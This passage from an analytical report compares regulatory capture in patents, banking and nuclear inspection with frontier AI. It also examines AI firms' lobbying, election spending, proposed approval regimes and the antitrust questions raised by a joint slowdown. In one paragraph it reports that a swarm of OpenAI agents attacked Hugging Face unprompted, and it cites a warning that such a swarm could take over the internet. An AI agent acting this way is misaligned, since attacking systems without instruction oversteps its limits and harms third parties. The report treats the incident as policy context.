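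Beim's findings have a similar weakness as proof of cultural capture. The supervisor's remark describes a change soon after contact with the bank began, and that timing could distinguish capture from ideology. But the remark is one person's recollection, and nobody compared these examiners with similar examiners elsewhere. The officials' attempt to remove the remark is better evidence that it embarrassed them than that it was true.

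Nuclear power plants have inspectors on site too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally stations at least two at each plant. It has long limited how many years an inspector can stay at one site, recently to a maximum of seven, to stop inspectors from becoming too attached to the people they inspect.

Rotation would solve only part of the New York Fed's problem. If deference can begin within three weeks, a seven-year limit comes far too late to prevent it, and moving examiners around doesn't make their managers more willing to support them. Rotation is meant to reduce cultural capture, but it could increase information capture, because a new inspector knows less about the site and has to rely more on the company's explanations.

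Nuclear inspectors have another advantage that may matter more, which is that a plant's licence sets detailed technical limits. An inspector can often show that a pump or valve has failed a written requirement. Bank examiners more often have to argue about whether a policy or a way of managing risk is good enough, and it is easier for a bank to talk them out of that kind of judgement.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

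The best statistical evidence on the revolving door comes from patents. Many examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office leave after a few years for better-paid jobs, nearly always at the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) used about a million examiner decisions to test whether examiners had been more generous to the firms that later hired them.

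Some examiners are more lenient with everybody, and some law firms file better applications, so Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions across firms and each firm's results across examiners. Examiners had little chance to pick out easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each technical speciality.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the version of the analysis with the most controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 extra patents per 100 applications.

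An innocent explanation is still possible. An examiner might approve a firm's applications because they are excellent, and then want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at nearby firms that might have hired the examiner but did not. If examiners were trying to please possible employers, these firms should have benefited too.

| Comparison | Difference in outcome |
|---|---|
| Firm that later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 more grants per 100 applications |
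| Other firms in the same postal code | 4.2 to 7.5 more |
| Other firms elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 more |
| Later citations of patents granted to the hiring firm | 21% to 27% fewer |

Examiners who later left the patent office were also more generous in granting patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring more. The extra patents received few citations, which suggests that they were of lower quality, and this would not be expected if examiners simply admired the firms' work.

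Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. They also warn against concluding that governments should restrict officials' later jobs. Such limits could discourage talented people from joining government, and the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder.

Other research has found the opposite incentive. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces American financial law. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, the law firms that defend companies against the Commission tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. A prosecutor who wants such a job therefore has a reason to be tough, because winning hard cases shows skill. Patent examiners who later left were more lenient than their colleagues even towards firms that never hired them,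 so the patent office and the Commission do seem to differ.

The results are still partly compatible. DeHaan and colleagues did not find that prosecutors were harsher towards the defendants whose lawyers later hired them. A prosecutor could be tough in general and still go easy on the clients of a firm they hoped to join.

Visibility may explain much of the difference between the agencies. A prosecutor's cases are public, and a law firm wants a lawyer who can win. Few people outside the firm concerned notice a patent examiner's decisions, but the firm sees the examiner's name at the top of each letter. Supervisors must review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that review as mostly a rubber stamp. If this explanation is right, officials are most likely to do favours where only the company will notice.

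Strict rules can also make former officials more valuable. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that after a large increase in the regulations they faced, companies appointed between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators. The companies may want help obeying the new rules or fighting them. In either case, an official who cared only about future job offers might prefer more regulation. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a review of such studies on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that whether the revolving door does good or harm depends on the agency.

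### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

Frontier AI, like aircraft manufacturing, has few firms. A government office that oversees only a handful of developers will deal with the same people repeatedly, and it can't easily punish one developer without affecting a large part of the industry. But no agency yet decides who may build a frontier model, so regulators can't protect established firms the way the Civil Aeronautics Board did, though an approval regime could make that possible.

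Expertise is scarce in AI too. The people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn more by working for a developer, much as patent examiners can at a law firm. Whether the prospect of a developer job makes testers lenient or tough probably depends on what developers look for when hiring and on who else can see the testers' work.

The closest resemblance to frontier AI is that the company holds information its overseer may lack. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and which employees raised concerns, just as Boeing knew about the 10-second simulator result. A government tester who has the model but not these records could be in the FAA's position with MCAS, responsible for judging a system without knowing what its makers have learned about it.

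Frontier AI, however, has no settled safety standard. Investigators could compare Boeing's simulator result with an assumed response time of four seconds, and a nuclear inspector can check a valve against the plant's licence. An AI overseer who accepts a developer's argument that a model is safe enough is more like a bank examiner who accepts a bank's risk policy. The lack of a standard makes the overseer easier to persuade. It also makes any capture harder to prove, because there is no agreed standard that the overseer failed to enforce.

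AI products also change much faster. The FAA spent five years certifying the 737 MAX, while frontier developers often release new models within months of each other. An overseer's knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the overseer has more need to ask the developer for explanations. A seven-year limit on an inspector's stay would cover many generations of models.

Researchers probably can't repeat the patent study for AI either. It relied on a million similar decisions that the patent office had assigned almost at random, whereas AI overseers will make few decisions, about models that differ from one another. Evidence of capture in AI is more likely to come from internal documents, recordings and whistleblowers, as it did at Boeing and the New York Fed, where most of it became public only after the damage was done.

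## Do frontier AI companies want stronger rules or weaker ones?

Frontier developers are often accused of wanting strict rules to shut out smaller rivals, and also of wanting weak rules or none. Both accusations can be true of the same company. It may want a demanding federal law but no state laws, or mandatory safety tests but no liability for harm that the tests miss.

Anthropic is the company most often accused of seeking strict rules for its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. OpenAI is more often accused of seeking weak rules. It promotes state safety laws, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the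 venue* that its president helps fund a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC wants a federal rule that stops states from making their own AI laws, which is known as preemption.

### What each company has asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The same year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked senators for a "testing and auditing regime", according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative.

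The companies divided when California considered a specific bill, SB 1047, in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it contained no licensing requirement, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now SpaceXAI), supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic has since asked for stronger rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei writes that the company at first backed only transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He asks for an approval regime in which qualified testers would check models above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government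 could then block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

OpenAI's plan of the same month did not go that far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not approve or block them, and federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the request included "gates" before deployment, which sounds closer to Amodei's position. But Lehane did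 not endorse a particular bill, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* notes that Congress would still have to decide how much authority the evaluators got. That decision matters because a required test is a much weaker rule if a company can release a model that fails it.

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks's claim that Hassabis and Amodei also support a "FINRA for AI". FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, who are American stockbrokers.

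A company's chief executive and its senior staff may want different things. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in an "AI OPEC". But Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief scientist was among more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed a statement in July asking the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case the world needed one.

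Some of the strongest opposition to new rules comes from investors. Sacks calls the FINRA plan a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicts that models would wait in line while China moved ahead. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. An investor in start-ups may sincerely believe that regulation is harmful and also profit from its absence.

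### Would compliance costs keep newcomers out?

How high a barrier to entry a rule creates depends partly on whom it exempts. Suppose that obeying a new law costs every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size:

| Yearly revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Same, with firms under $500m exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 10% | 0 |
| $499m | 2% | 0 |
| $501m | 2% | 2% |
| $5bn | 0.2% | 0.2% |
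| $50bn | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Suppose a law costs a company with $100 million in revenue the same amount as one with $50 billion. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's cost is 500 times as high, which is the effect that critics of Anthropic have in mind. With an exemption, the smaller company pays nothing. Amodei gave this answer in August 2026, saying that the rules Anthropic supports slow the frontier labs and leave smaller rivals room to compete, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation to box* (2026).

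The table uses the state laws' $500 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would apply its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. For the smallest company that met both conditions, $10 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue and 0.3% of AI spending.

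*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the cost of regulation. They could be right. An exempt company may still pay lawyers to confirm that it is exempt, and large customers may demand the same audits that the law requires of bigger developers. A growing company also faces the full cost as soon as its revenue passes the threshold.

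The $10 million figure may be too low as well. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company that makes $50 billion a year but 40% for one that makes $500 million. Nobody has proposed making every developer spend that much, but a rule requiring similar scrutiny could be a serious barrier for a company just above the threshold.

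For most challengers, though, training costs seem a much bigger obstacle. A company that has raised $1 billion to train a frontier model is unlikely to give up over another $10 million.

Delay could do more damage than fees. Amuseonx imagines a system in which only three firms qualify as inspectors and every appointment takes nine months. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would use up $180 million while it waited, 18 times the yearly compliance cost in the table. An established developer might lose more money in total from a late release, but it could keep selling its older models.

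A revenue exemption would spare that start-up the wait. But Amodei's June proposal set its threshold by computing power, so it could cover a well-funded newcomer with hardly any revenue. Such companies are also the most likely to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI. The accusation that strict rules protect established developers is therefore fairly weak when based on paperwork costs, but stronger when based on queues for approval.

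The American Conservative suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A regulator with the power to reverse releases might therefore demand more proof of safety before anyone published a model's weights. There could be good safety reasons for this requirement, but it would still help the companies that keep their weights private.

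### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can sincerely support a rule that also burdens someone's rivals. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for religious reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly support the same politicians.

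Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Anthropic, but casts the company as both preacher and bootlegger. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators and wants governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. The newspaper calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden because the state will then impose it on competitors.

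But a company that sincerely feared AI would also ask for stronger rules, because it may lose customers if it pays for safety and its competitors don't. We therefore can't infer from the request alone whether the fear is sincere.

The details of a rule are more revealing, because the motives lead to different choices there. Baptists, unlike bootleggers, would have welcomed police raids on illegal sellers. Similarly, a developer that wanted to shut out start-ups would want the law to cover them, but Anthropic says it wants them exempt. This counts against the crudest version of the accusation, but it doesn't show how Anthropic feels about rivals big enough to be covered, such as Meta and SpaceXAI.

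Even Sacks said in March 2026 that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons and not to exclude competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, its conduct would probably not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, which requires an intention to serve the industry's own interests. It might still count under Wei and colleagues' definition, because a sincere company can persuade a government to adopt a bad policy.

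### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

The argument about motives became a legal one on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on frontier developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

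His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. He wrote that the second step would require the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

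Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel" (post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

The law at issue is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

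A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not defend themselves by arguing that it was harmful.

In Felstead's analysis, the risk grows as the commitment gets firmer. Companies that each decide alone to pause face little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. Signing separate contracts with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses is riskier, and signing a formal pact is riskier still. The binding promises, checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work would also help to prove an illegal agreement. If Congress ordered developers to stop at certain danger levels, most of the problem would go away, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

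Sacks's advice runs into the same difficulty. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", but such an agreement could get them sued. His advice is legally safe only if each company slows down on its own. Anthropic has argued that one company pausing alone would only change who is in front. That argument is less convincing if the top two are as far ahead as Sacks believes, but each would still have to trust the other to slow down too.

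A slowdown could also be profitable. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. If every developer slowed equally, the leader would keep its lead and all of them might spend less on racing, but if only the leaders slowed, their rivals would catch up.

Competition officials from both parties doubted that the companies needed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said asking for regulation and an exemption together sounded like "moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His predecessor, Lina Khan, and the former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter thought existing law was enough. A 2014 government statement gives the officials' view some support, because it allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. But it doesn't cover agreements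 about how fast to develop products, the part of Amodei's plan whose legality most needs to be clarified.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would go ahead without an antitrust exemption, and that Lehane confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver, though Cohere has its own commercial interest in the outcome.

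On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Their complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate its case from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

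Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much broader than permission for certain safety conversations, and it would be harder to stop competitors from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Which positions cost a company something?

A company's position is better evidence of its motives if a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to take the same position. Support for the state transparency laws is weak evidence because the fines are small for companies the size of Anthropic and OpenAI, and both were already publishing safety plans.

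Amodei's request for a government power to block releases is more informative, because that power would give officials control over Anthropic's own products, and members of the Trump administration have publicly attacked the company. He did ask for protection against political favouritism, and a company that expected to pass the tests before its rivals would have less to lose. Even so, the request is hard to explain purely as a way to get rid of start-ups.

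Companies can also accept constraints without waiting for a law. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators before anyone required its competitors to do so. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Sacks argues that such caution is simply good business, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous lawsuits.

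Accepting liability would be stronger evidence that a developer wants strict rules. The commentator Erick Erickson argues in a Townhall column, which he says Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote, that audits are a fixed cost large companies absorb easily, whereas liability grows with what a product does. He adds that Amodei's September essay never mentions product liability. A developer that offered to pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault would risk a great deal of money, although a rich company might survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up.

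Volunteering for liability is much better evidence that a developer wants stronger rules than obeying a liability law. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, and developers that sell there will have to comply. OpenAI did support California's SB 813, but the voluntary audits under that law could help a developer in court.

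Opposing federal preemption seems likely to raise an AI company's costs, because one national rule is usually cheaper to follow than many state ones. In 2025 Anthropic's Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* described this as an attempt to hold back rivals, and differing state laws may be hardest on small companies. Anthropic's position also caused it political trouble, as Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy".

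OpenAI's support for preemption is ambiguous in a different way. Its June plan would replace state laws on frontier risks with federal duties, which could be stronger or weaker than those laws. If Congress weakened the proposed duties and OpenAI still supported preemption, the accusation that the company wants to avoid rules would become much more convincing. Withdrawing its support in that case would be good evidence that it wanted the federal duties.

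## How do AI companies influence the rules, and has it changed them?

AI companies now spend record sums on lobbying and elections. They also influence policy by advising officials, funding research, publishing their own safety standards and hiring people from government. Most of this happens in private, so researchers have had to rely on interviews, press reports and companies' written comments to agencies.

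### Which channels matter most?

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
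|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage of AI |

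Agenda-setting influences which questions officials ask. One expert said companies like to argue about technical details because they have far more data than officials. Another complained that attention to chatbots' text and images had left police and military uses of the same models largely undiscussed.

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload (the flood of documents that Wagner described), and only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors. Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

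These counts reflect what experts found important, and experts can be wrong about what changes a law. Showing them all the same table may also have prompted answers they would not have thought of themselves. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law, so the experts had no finished law to judge.

Congressional hearings give some support to the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings that one Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, so senators heard mostly the industry's view of which problems needed solving. Industry witnesses didn't always argue for weak rules, however, since Altman proposed licensing at one of these hearings.

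### What can a count of news stories show?

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest catalogue of influence tactics in AI. It lists 27 "capture mechanisms" and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. These instances do not amount to 249 cases of regulatory capture.

The list includes lobbying and bribery, but also exaggerating what a product can do, complaining that rules are unfair and disregarding existing law. An article about a company accused of breaching copyright could therefore count, even if the company had not tried to influence any official. The count does not measure whether any policy turned out worse for the public.

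The results also depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from their own collection of articles about regulation and industry narratives, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how often companies lobby, since a reporter covering a summit may never hear about a private meeting.

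Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable procedure, but so much initial disagreement suggests that other people might have produced quite different totals.

Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers also cautioned that they could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and the public's loss of influence. A count of press reports can establish that journalists described a tactic and which arguments accompanied it, but finding out whether an argument changed a law requires examining the law itself. The most common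 argument, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

### Do companies flood regulators with evidence?

Researchers can observe one channel of influence directly in the written comments that American agencies receive from the public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

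In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were using these comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

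This is decent evidence against the simplest version of Wagner's theory, but the study's design doesn't rule out other versions. Wagner worried about the volume of material, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached to comments, where a company might put its most technical material. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and a company can leave the legal argument to its association and keep its own letter short.

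Tran and colleagues did not test whether any comment changed a rule. They cite research by Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

### Can safety research be used against oversight?

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to influence regulation. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between attempts to avoid an existing law and attempts to change what the law will be. A company would be avoiding the law if it encrypted data so that a privacy rule no longer applied, and trying to change it if it developed safety tests and persuaded lawmakers to rely on their voluntary use instead of binding rules.

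One of their examples is Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In comments on the draft EU AI Act, Google said that prioritizing privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. Both companies used a real technical issue to argue for lighter requirements.

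Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone or that the companies are insincere. AI testing was immature in 2024, and a law that required a bad test could have done harm. A company's actions as the science improves are more informative. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block releases, which fits real uncertainty in 2024 better than a plan to delay regulation forever. But a developer can benefit from even two years without binding rules.

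AI companies still make voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". If members of Congress cited it as a reason to drop a bill, that would support Yew and Judge's argument.

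### What has the lobbying money bought?

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Including the first-half figures in Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), Anthropic spent $5.64 million in the first nine months of the year and OpenAI spent $3.75 million.

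Older technology companies have spent this much for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta led the big technology firms in the third quarter with $5.9 million. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on issues other than AI, such as app stores and tariffs.

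Lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not necessarily what it wanted. Anthropic's included export controls and the AI provisions of a child safety bill, while OpenAI's included safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. A rise in lobbying spending could therefore mean that a company is fighting regulation, asking for it, or trying to get a subsidy for its data centres.

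In Brussels, access to officials may be a better measure of influence than money. Wei and colleagues report that 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023 were with industry. Kitson (2026) reports in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* that a Financial Times analysis found Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company. Companies affected by a detailed law have good reasons to ask for meetings, but so do people who might be harmed by AI, who seem to get far fewer.

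American lobbyists have so far failed to get a federal ban on state AI laws, the policy many AI companies and investors wanted most. Republicans in Congress dropped the proposed ten-year ban in 2025 after Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025).

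### Where the election money won and lost

Two rival networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which favours preemption, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta had launched a separate group, partly to oppose state regulation.

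Public First, which favors regulation, spent more than $63 million, and its opponent Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about these groups when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is stronger if one counts technology donors' other political gifts. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, though he has many interests besides AI.

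| Contest | AI-linked spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | $8m against Alex Bores by Leading the Future; $15m for Bores by Public First | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham by two industry-backed committees | Graham lost |
| Montana and North Carolina | More than $500,000 for Aaron Flint and Lori Buckhout by a Leading the Future committee | Both lost |
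| North Carolina House primary | More than $1.6m for Valerie Foushee by a Public First committee | Foushee won |
| California House | $3m from Public First to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |

Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future presented its campaign against Bores as a warning to other politicians. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on that race and still lost, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Graham's defeat was even more striking, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

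Leading the Future's candidates had won 41 of 48 races when NDTV Profit published its count, with two still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

A donor may value the gratitude of a candidate who is likely to win anyway more than helping an ally win an extra seat. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it thought its spending there would do more to shape candidates' approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The two largest networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).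 The Intercept's explanation was that the networks pulled back once they saw how unpopular AI was.

Fear could influence politicians too. A state legislator who saw Bores lose might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, whatever caused the defeat. Researchers could test both effects by checking whether members who received the money, or who feared a campaign against them, changed their positions on AI more than similar colleagues did. The Congress elected in November 2026 has not yet taken office, so it has no votes to study.

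### Moves between government and developers

People have moved in both directions between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US government's testing institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, on the condition that he not lobby the government for them during his first two years out of office.

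Wei and colleagues describe two earlier cases in which an official's move from government to an AI company may have given the company access to policymakers. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, the former digital minister Cédric O co-founded the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act.

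In their 100 articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten instances of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four involved officials who still owned part of a company while in office. That is a more direct conflict of interest than the prospect of a later job, because the official could profit from a decision without waiting for an offer.

Even so, none of these moves shows that an official did a company a favour. Christiano's move also illustrates the benefit of hiring from industry, because a testing body needs people who understand how developers train models.

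The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in AI, but several expected it to matter more once governments began enforcing rules. One said industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Officials at the EU's AI Office and New York's new oversight office may now be in that position.

### Did industry weaken the California bill?

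Comparing successive versions of a law tests companies' influence more directly than looking at spending totals. If a duty that companies opposed disappears from a bill, researchers can ask who wanted it removed and what else might have led legislators to remove it. California and New York each started with a bill that would have banned some model releases and ended up with a transparency law.

| Rule | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 as signed (2025) | RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
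|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
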